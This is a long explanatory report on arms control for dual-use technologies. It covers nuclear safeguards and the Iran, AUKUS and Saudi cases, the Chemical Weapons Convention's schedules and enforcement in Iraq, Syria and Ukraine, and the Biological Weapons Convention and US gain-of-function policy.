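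A peaceful nuclear explosive and a nuclear weapon both release an enormous amount of energy in an instant, and designers who successfully test one learn about the other. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the 1974 device was a bomb. In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit individual peaceful explosions to 150 kilotons, the same limit they had set for weapons tests, because a higher limit would have let either side test large weapons under a civilian label. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, bans both kinds of explosion.

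Governments found it fairly easy to abandon this exemption because its benefits had been disappointing. The American programme had already ended in 1977, after years of public opposition, high costs and radioactive gas that nobody wanted to buy. If nuclear explosions had become the normal way to dig a harbour, ending the exemption would have been much harder. India's test affected the reactor trade more immediately by prompting the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tighten their conditions.

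### Iran

Iran joined the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons, and in 2015 it accepted much stricter limits in a deal with six world powers. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, the level of power-reactor fuel, and stockpile at most 300 kg. It also applied the Additional Protocol. American officials calculated that under these limits Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

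The agreement was verifiable enough to work for a while, but it lacked lasting political support. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but the United States left in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and started enriching uranium to 60% that April.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That contains 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. By the formula used earlier, enriching enough of it to 90% for one bomb would take about 114 separative work units. That is roughly a thousandth of what a plant that fuels a big power reactor does in a year, so a secret plant could be very small.

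Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, but they left inspectors with much less information. Iran has not let the IAEA back into any of the bombed sites. The agency had planned to visit a new enrichment plant near Isfahan on the day the bombing began, and it still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is increasingly worried about the lack of access.

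A second war began on 28 February 2026. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but a 60-day period for nuclear talks ended on 17 August without a deal, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. In a confidential report in November, the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, which is different from finding that Iran has diverted it.

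In early December 2026 Iran's position has three main parts:

- Iran says that it has not suspended its commitments under the NPT, although hardliners there have raised the prospect of a bomb, as Dominican Republic Post's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026) reports.
- It will not readmit inspectors to the attacked sites until the IAEA condemns the attacks. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, repeated this on 29 November, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.
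- It will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal with the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

Iran argues that inspectors' findings could help its enemies choose targets. An editorial in The Jewish Press, *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), answers that no clause of the NPT suspends inspections until the IAEA makes a political statement, and that openness is the best protection against attack. The first point is strong, but the second is harder to accept after 2025, when Israel bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting. Still, a government that wanted to hide a diversion of nuclear material could use the same security argument, and without access nobody outside Iran can tell whether it is doing so.

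The danger in this crisis comes from Iran's enrichment plants and its stockpile of enriched uranium. The country's only large power reactor, at Bushehr, has played almost no part, and IAEA inspectors visited it in September.

### What do the statistics show?

These cases could be exceptions, so political scientists have looked for a pattern across many countries. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) used more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to test whether countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire the bomb. It adjusted for other influences such as industrial capacity and military disputes.

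Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, especially when they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors. He argues that civilian help makes a weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that it will succeed. He used India and South Africa as case studies.

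Civilian nuclear aid made countries several times as likely to start a weapons programme, but the absolute risk was still small because such decisions are rare. In a hypothetical example where aid raised a country's yearly chance of starting a programme from 0.1% to 0.5%, its chance over 20 years would rise from about 2% to about 10%, and most recipients would still never try.

Christoph Bluth and other critics replied in the same journal, *International Security*, in 2010. A central objection was that the correlation does not show whether the help or the desire for a bomb came first. In Pakistan, the desire led to the request for help: its leaders decided to seek a weapon in 1972 and then tried to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. But India and South Africa both received research reactors years before they decided to build weapons. Even in such cases, a government might accept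 civilian help early to keep a weapons option open, and counting agreements would not detect that motive.

The agreements also vary widely, from training hospital physicists to supplying a reactor, and some led to very little trade. Matthew Kroenig, another of the 2010 critics, found in separate research that help specifically with enrichment, plutonium extraction or weapon design strongly predicted which countries got the bomb.

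Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) used data from 1954 to 2000 to compare countries that had or were building power reactors with other countries. Those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. By Miller's count, only five countries began seeking weapons after starting an energy programme (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan), and only India and Pakistan acquired them.

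Miller accepts that energy programmes give countries skills useful for building weapons, but he argues that two political effects make proliferation less likely. An energy programme attracts attention, so foreign governments are more likely to discover secret weapons work. It also makes sanctions more painful, because the country depends on foreign fuel, parts and loans. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea was planning to buy a French plutonium extraction plant, and the United States and Canada threatened to withhold help with its power reactors. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

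Five cases are too few to rule out a real effect. Chance could plausibly produce five cases if the expected number were anywhere from about 2 to about 12, so "not significantly more likely" doesn't mean "equally likely". Countries that choose nuclear power may also differ in other ways, such as having closer ties to the United States.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of civilian cooperation, including research reactors like CIRUS, while Miller looked at power programmes. The evidence is consistent with the view that research reactors, training and fuel-cycle plants sometimes help a country towards the bomb, while power reactors with imported fuel give outsiders leverage over the country using them. Neither study can establish how many countries would have sought weapons if nobody had offered civilian help.

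### The exemption for submarine fuel

The NPT bans nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosives, but not every military use of nuclear energy. A country without nuclear weapons can legally run a submarine on highly enriched uranium. Submarines spend months at sea and their reactors contain military secrets, so ordinary inspections are impractical. Article 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a country to arrange with the IAEA to suspend normal safeguards on the fuel while it is in use.

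No country has ever concluded such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, but Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks. Australia is acquiring submarines from the United States and Britain under the 2021 AUKUS pact. American and British submarines use weapons-grade uranium, and each carries enough for several bombs.

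The AUKUS governments have a reasonable legal case, set out in the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). They argue that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors and that the treaty permits transfers at any enrichment level for uses other than weapons. Australia will receive the fuel in sealed reactors designed to last the submarine's whole life, and has promised not to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Stealing material would mean cutting open an expensive submarine's reactor, which its suppliers would probably notice.

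The larger risk is that a less trustworthy country will ask for the same treatment. The head of the IAEA warned in 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). Iran had told the agency in 2018 that it planned to develop naval reactors. A country with its own enrichment plants could use a submarine programme to justify its need for highly enriched uranium, and then to remove some of it from normal inspection.

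South Korea formally asked to begin Article 14 talks in September 2026. It plans to import uranium enriched to no more than 20% and make the fuel at home. This is safer than using weapons-grade material, but inspectors will also have to track the uranium through a Korean fuel factory. China objected in November, saying that all IAEA member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the agency can negotiate the terms itself, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The IAEA has said it will submit any finished arrangement to its board.

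### Enrichment in Saudi Arabia

The United States is considering whether to help Saudi Arabia start enriching uranium. The Saudi crown prince has said that the kingdom would get a bomb if Iran did. In July 2026 the two countries signed a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement, which requires a two-year study of whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia would make commercial sense. If the study finds that it would, one option is a plant that Americans would build and run on Saudi soil. Otherwise, Saudi Arabia could still enrich by itself or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites. Any enrichment would start below 5% but could reach 20% after further approval, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*.

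The U.S.-Saudi agreement does not require the Additional Protocol. A separate arrangement between the two governments provides extra checks, but these appear to apply only where the countries work together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) and AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Ordinary IAEA safeguards would still cover declared material elsewhere, but Iraq showed how much a country can do without declaring it.

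Supporters have two main replies. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the inspection terms satisfactory, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that without a deal Saudi Arabia might turn to China or Russia, as The Times of Israel's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports. Rubio's argument resembles Miller's, since only a supplier can threaten to withdraw. But that leverage is strongest while the customer depends on imported fuel, and a Saudi enrichment plant would reduce that dependence.

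The deal could also loosen an older limit on the United Arab Emirates. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the country gave up enrichment and plutonium extraction but secured the right to ask for new terms if a neighbour got better ones.

In early December 2026 the US Senate is preparing to vote on a resolution to block the Saudi agreement. The resolution's sponsors call the agreement "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). It can take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress vote against it, and the president could veto their resolution. President Trump has said the agreement does not allow enrichment and depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel. The text, however, leaves enrichment open to later American approval and contains no condition about Israel. The administration has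 kept two accompanying letters classified.

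## How does the ban on chemical weapons leave the chemical industry free?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on uranium and plutonium, but chemical inspectors have no such short list because thousands of industrial substances are poisonous. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and manufacturers now use it to make foam for mattresses and hard plastic for spectacle lenses. A treaty that banned every chemical able to kill people would close much of the industry, but if it banned only a list of known poisons, weapon-makers could look for new ones.

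The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids both problems by banning toxic chemicals according to their intended purpose. It has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, runs the inspections.

### The general-purpose criterion

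Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons by default, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

The OPCW lists four groups of permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities
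- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Outsiders can check the condition about types and quantities even when they can't see what the owner intends. A waterworks can justify holding 20 tonnes of chlorine but not a gram of sarin, which is the wrong type of chemical. If a hospital holds a few grams of a toxic cancer drug, the quantity fits its purpose, but a tonne would be too much.

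The criterion also covers poisons that are not on any list. In 2018, according to the British government, Russian operatives used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, an attack that led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. No Novichok was then on the treaty's lists, but the attack still broke the treaty because it served no permitted purpose. Members added Novichoks the following year, the first time they had changed the lists. The criterion also applies to molecules that nobody has made yet, including any designed with an AI model, and to the misuse of legal farm products. Spraying weedkiller on a field is farming, but deliberately poisoning people with it could count as chemical warfare, as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains.

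### The three schedules

Inspectors can't visit every place that holds something poisonous. The treaty therefore has an annex that sorts certain chemicals into three lists, called schedules, which determine what companies must report and where inspectors go. *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the OPCW's annotated edition of the annex, stresses that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so a chemical missing from them can still be one.

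| Category | Main criteria | Examples | Declare a site above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | A past weapon, a close relative of one or a late-stage precursor, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 g for medicine or research; any amount for protective work | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | A significant risk, but not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (inks and dyes) | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
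| Schedule 3 | A past weapon or important precursor that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | The plant might be adaptable to weapons work | Many plastics ingredients, drugs and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The schedules reflect usefulness as well as danger. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide have killed many people, but they are in Schedule 3 because so many factories need them. The negotiators also exempted a single insecticide, fonofos, which would otherwise belong to a family of chemicals in Schedule 2.

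The last row of the table covers factories that make none of the listed chemicals but have equipment that could make them. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

### Phosgene and a cancer drug

Suppose a company makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns it into foam. It must tell its government how much it made last year and how much it expects to make next year, and the government passes this on to the OPCW. It doesn't have to declare how much phosgene it consumes, though it would have to for a Schedule 2 chemical. Inspectors may arrive with five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours. They compare the declaration with the company's records, tour the plant and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals.

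Inspectors don't try to account for every kilogram of phosgene, as nuclear inspectors do with plutonium. A measurement error of 1% at this plant would be 500 tonnes. They can check whether the plant looks like a foam factory, but they can't prove that no phosgene has gone missing.

The rules for Schedule 1 are much stricter, even for medicine. In 1942 doctors at Yale treated a lymphoma patient with nitrogen mustard, a close relative of mustard gas, and so began modern chemotherapy. One form of it, now called chlormethine, is still used in a gel for a rare skin lymphoma. It is also in Schedule 1, so the following limits apply:

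- A country may have no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for medicine or research without an international declaration.
- A facility that makes more needs government approval and must accept inspections. Outside a country's one main small-scale facility, the limit is 10 kg a year.
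- Exports may go only to other members, which may not pass them on. Both governments normally have to notify the OPCW 30 days in advance.

These limits have little effect on patients because the gel is only 0.016% chlormethine. A 60-gram tube contains about 10 milligrams, so 10 kg would be enough for a million tubes. A similar limit on phosgene would shut down the foam industry.

In Britain, the system places a light burden on most companies. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the department collects information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 it licensed 11 to hold Schedule 1 chemicals for medical, pharmaceutical or research purposes, and only two of those could make them. The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain that year, three of them at plants that make unlisted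 organic chemicals. At that rate, each of the 66 organisations that declared such production could expect an inspection about once every 22 years.

### What the treaty has achieved

By July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, with the United States the last to finish. By August 2025 they had also destroyed 74 of the 97 weapons factories they had declared and converted the other 23 to peaceful use, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

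OPCW inspectors had also made 4,891 visits to industrial sites in more than 80 countries. They used to make 241 a year, as Diplomat Magazine reported, but the plan for 2024 and 2025 was 200 a year.

These figures cover only what governments chose to declare. To check for secret work, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection, at short notice and anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country can't refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it. No country has ever asked for one. Governments may worry that inspectors would find nothing and seem to clear a guilty country, or that the accused country would retaliate with its own demand.

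National laws are also incomplete in some countries. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) counted 131 members with laws covering all the basic measures the treaty requires, 36 with partial laws and 26 that had passed none or had not reported any. A company in one of those 26 countries might break the treaty's rules without committing a crime under national law.

### Iraq's pesticide plants

Iraq built its chemical weapons industry in the 1980s under the State Establishment for Pesticide Production. West German companies supplied much of the equipment. Pesticide production was a plausible cover because Iraqi farms needed pesticides and their chemistry is similar to that of nerve agents. German chemists first discovered nerve agents in the 1930s while looking for better insecticides.

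Iraq made these weapons before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but not making or storing them, so Iraq broke no treaty until its army used the weapons. In March 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iranian soldiers had been attacked with mustard gas and a nerve agent. The Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no penalty. Iraq kept using them, and in 1988 its forces killed as many as 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja.

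The pesticide story deceived some exporters, but after 1984 the world knew what Iraq was doing. The main problems then were a gap in the law and governments that had little wish to punish Iraq because they wanted it to hold off Iran.

The Convention closed the legal gap by banning production and storage. It also made it harder to trade in chemicals that can be used to make weapons. Iraq had imported large amounts of thiodiglycol, a chemical also used in inks and dyes. Thiodiglycol is now in Schedule 2, so members may not sell it to countries outside the treaty, and plants that handle more than a tonne a year must declare it. In 2005 a Dutch court jailed Frans van Anraat, a businessman who had sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of it, for complicity in war crimes.

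A pesticide factory could still provide cover for making chemical weapons, especially if it switches between products and inspectors rarely visit. Inspectors can take samples, which may reveal traces of chemicals that don't match the factory's declaration, but only if they visit the right factory at the right time.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, more than 1,400 by some counts. Inspectors supervised the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. In April 2014, before this work was finished, Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine cylinders on villages held by the opposition.

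Chlorine isn't in any of the schedules. In April 1915 German troops released about 150 tonnes of it at Ypres, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. The world's chemical plants now make roughly that much every minute or two. Cities use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and factories use it to make PVC, medicines and thousands of other products.

Adding chlorine to Schedule 3 would create a lot of paperwork without preventing its use as a weapon. Producers would have to report output above 30 tonnes a year, but a military unit needs only a few cylinders, which it can take from a waterworks. The treaty's definition already covers this use, since chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone intends to poison people with it. But the treaty lacks a practical way to stop the owner of a legal cylinder from misusing it.

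By January 2026 an OPCW team had issued four reports blaming Syrian government forces for chemical attacks and one blaming the Islamic State group. One of the four concerned Douma, where chlorine killed 43 people in April 2018. An OPCW staff member had complained that an early draft on Douma was misleading, but the organisation's head defended its findings. A separate team blamed the Syrian air force in January 2023, nearly five years after the attack.

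Enforcement was weaker. In 2017 Russia vetoed UN sanctions on Syria and ended a joint UN-OPCW investigation by blocking its renewal. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks. The suspension was mostly symbolic because Syria kept its allies.

Syria had also hidden part of its older weapons programme. Inspectors said for more than a decade that its declaration was incomplete, but they couldn't find what was missing until President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The new government has since let them visit many more places. Syria had declared 26 sites, and more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. In May 2026 inspectors found a large undeclared stock of chemical weapons, and in August they verified the destruction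 of 42 aerial bombs, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

Material can disappear even when a government cooperates. When inspectors went to examine 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo in January 2026, Syrian officials told them the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

### The law-enforcement exemption

In October 2002 Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol of drugs related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the drugs. Police can't control the dose in a crowded room, where an amount that puts one person to sleep may stop another from breathing.

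It wasn't clear that Russia had broken the treaty. The treaty defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as unlisted chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects disappear soon after exposure ends. The Moscow gas doesn't fit that description. But the exemption covers law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that police may use other chemicals. On this reading, the theatre operation was legal if the type and quantity of the drug suited its purpose.

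Critics worried less about a second theatre siege than about a government developing knockout gases and ways to spread them for its police, then giving both to its army. Members disagreed about the exemption for years. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, Daoudi, Hart and colleagues (2012) saw limited scope for agreement on such chemicals, though they thought consultations might be possible.

In December 2021 the members voted 85 to 10, with Russia opposed, that using aerosols of chemicals that act on the central nervous system is not consistent with law enforcement. This was the treaty's clearest failure of definition, and fixing it took 19 years. The decision doesn't cover other ways of delivering these drugs, such as darts. It also interprets the treaty without amending it, so a government that rejects the interpretation may claim that the old exemption still applies.

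Tear gas remains legal for police but not as a method of warfare, even though armies may use bullets and bombs. One reason is that soldiers who see a cloud of gas can't tell whether it is harmless, and may reply with something worse. Gas can also make other weapons deadlier by driving soldiers out of shelter. Russian forces are using it for this purpose in Ukraine, according to Dutch military intelligence, which also reported that they have used chloropicrin, a Schedule 3 chemical that can kill in enclosed spaces (IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) reprints the story).

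Ukraine reports more than 14,000 cases of Russian munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022. In November 2026 the OPCW announced that its approved laboratories had confirmed tear gas in samples from a Ukrainian trench, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. The laboratory result does not show who put it there. Russia denies the accusations and says that Ukraine uses toxic chemicals, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

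If Ukraine's account is right, the definition is clear and detection is improving, but enforcement is still weak. Counting tear-gas grenades in a barracks wouldn't have revealed a breach, because police and soldiers can legally hold them for riot control. A breach becomes visible only when someone uses them in battle. Thirty-four countries and the European Union have asked for an investigation to identify those responsible. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and failed again to regain it in November 2026, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote*. Russia can still veto any binding sanctions in the UN Security Council.

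## Why has the line been harder to hold in biology?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 defines what it bans by purpose, as the chemical weapons treaty later did. Article I forbids members ever to develop, make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons or equipment designed to spread such agents or toxins. The treaty has 189 members but no binding verification system (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Armes biologiques*, 2026).

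The BWC has none of the lists, reporting thresholds or inspectors that back up the chemical treaty's general-purpose criterion. Its members have agreed to report every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and vaccine plants, but many send nothing, and nobody checks the reports. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

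Quantity thresholds would be difficult to set in biology because microbes multiply. Nuclear inspectors look for 8 kg of missing plutonium, but a bacterium that divides every half-hour could in theory have about 280 trillion descendants a day later. So a government doesn't need a stockpile large enough to reveal its intentions. It can keep small samples, which a hospital laboratory might also hold, and grow more when it needs them.

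The type of germ rarely reveals the purpose of the work either, since doctors and vaccine makers have good reasons to handle most natural pathogens. Smallpox is the main exception. The virus no longer exists outside laboratories, and governments have agreed that only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep it. A sample held by anyone else is suspicious, just as a private uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

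An attacker may need very little material. In 2001 someone mailed a few grams of anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came from a laboratory doing permitted, defensive work.

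### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the BWC and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some, but its main task was to develop weapons for the military. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at roughly 40 sites.

The Soviet agency Biopreparat's factories didn't need to hold a large stockpile in peacetime. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the agency who moved to the United States in 1992, said that its plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if war came.

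Outsiders had one large clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent Western scientists found this plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989.

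British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They left convinced they had seen a weapons programme, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme was offensive and agreed to further visits, but these soon stopped. Western inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

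From 1995 BWC members negotiated a protocol that would have given the treaty declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001, when a draft of about 200 pages was nearly ready, the United States rejected it for three main reasons:

- The inspections would not catch cheats, because weapons work can hide in almost any laboratory.
- Inspectors might learn secrets about American biological defences or drug companies' products.
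- The protocol might weaken export controls on equipment and germs.

Supporters replied that imperfect inspections could still deter a government and that chemical companies had accepted visits since 1997. The draft also let hosts cover up sensitive equipment. Some critics added that American negotiators had helped weaken the inspections they now called inadequate.

A rough calculation shows that each side was partly right. Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories that could do weapons work. Inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year and have a 50% chance of detecting weapons work where it is happening. If only one laboratory is doing weapons work, the chance of catching it within ten years is about 10%. If 40 are, the chance of catching at least one in that time is about 98%. Inspections like these would probably expose a programme as large as Biopreparat but miss a small one. The 50%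 may be too high, given how the Soviet hosts explained away what visitors saw in 1991.

Without inspections, an innocent country can't easily clear itself either. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN Security Council voted down Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes for, three against and ten abstentions. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's security council, made a similar accusation about more than 300 laboratories around the world. He offered no documented evidence, according to La Nouvelle Tribune.

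BWC members returned to verification in December 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group has to make recommendations on verification and six other topics to a review conference in 2027. After its August 2026 session, it had only five negotiating days left, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science, but they still disagreed about trade. Some governments wanted easier access to biological materials and technology, while others wanted to keep their right to refuse risky transfers.

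The American position has shifted as well. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC, using an AI verification system. Better data analysis might help, but someone would still have to collect the data from countries that have never agreed to let inspectors in.

The range of threats to control is also growing. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment, and threats that AI makes possible.

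### When the defensive experiment is the dangerous one

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't mention research, and a country may study dangerous germs to protect itself from them. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American defence officials planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it. A weapon-maker would want to run the same test and would need the same strain to do it.

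Well-intentioned research can also cause harm if a germ escapes. Many experts acknowledge that the Covid-19 pandemic might have begun with an accident at a Chinese laboratory, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). American regulators have therefore tried to define risky experiments by what they might produce, regardless of their purpose.

Much of this argument concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless. According to a review summarised in *Most gain of function research is not dangerous* (2026), only 15 of roughly 20,000 papers that use the phrase in their title or abstract describe experiments that meet the federal criteria for dangerous research. Descriptions of some dangerous experiments omit the phrase, so regulators can't rely on it to find them.

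The table shows where the United States has drawn the line since 2004. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research.

| Rule | What it covered | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 report | Seven kinds of "experiments of concern", for review before they began | None directly, since it was only advice |
| 2012 policy | Seven effects, in work on 15 named germs and toxins | About 10 in the NIH's first review |
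| 2014 pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS deadlier or more easily spread through the air in mammals | 21 stopped, 10 of them later exempted |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced germs likely to spread widely and cause severe disease in people | 3 reviewed by early 2023 |
| 2024 policy | A much longer list of germs and experiments, in two categories | Overtaken by the 2025 order |
| 2025 order | Making any infectious agent or toxin more dangerous, if society could suffer significantly | 40 suspended in July 2025 |
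| 2026 policy | Seven effects, in work on any harmful biological agent | Not yet known |

### From review to pause, 2004 to 2017

Australian researchers trying to control mouse numbers accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. A few years later, in a 2004 report, a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink recommended that scientists review such experiments in advance, mostly without new laws. Some security specialists thought scientists couldn't be trusted to police themselves, while many biologists worried that even a short list of experiments to review would slow useful research.

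The first big test came in 2011, after two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave key details out of the two papers. It reversed itself in March 2012, unanimously on Kawaoka's revised paper but by only 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript like dual-use equipment and required him to get an export licence before sending it abroad.

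Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious disease institute, argued that the benefits of the bird flu experiments outweighed the risks because a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of such work, objects in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that the experiments couldn't predict the next pandemic, which turned out to be a coronavirus. Defenders make the more modest claim that the experiments gave scientists a better idea of how bird flu might adapt to people, as Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research* reports. That knowledge could be useful even if another virus caused the next pandemic.

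Accidents changed the debate in 2014. A government laboratory may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. One group of scientists, the Cambridge Working Group, called for a halt to the riskiest experiments. Another, Scientists for Science, answered that laboratories could do the work safely under existing rules. The government paused funding for 21 projects that October but soon exempted ten of them, mostly because officials judged them important for public health.

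The 2017 framework ended the pause and sent the riskiest proposals to a special panel. Researchers complained about delays. Critics who wanted stricter oversight complained that the panel met in secret and that it saw hardly any projects because the NIH decided which ones to send. For instance, the NIH never referred the coronavirus research it funded in Wuhan.

### From oversight to prohibition, 2024 to 2026

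The 2024 policy was meant to close such gaps. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review. Supporters of stricter control objected that funding agencies would still oversee the work they paid for.

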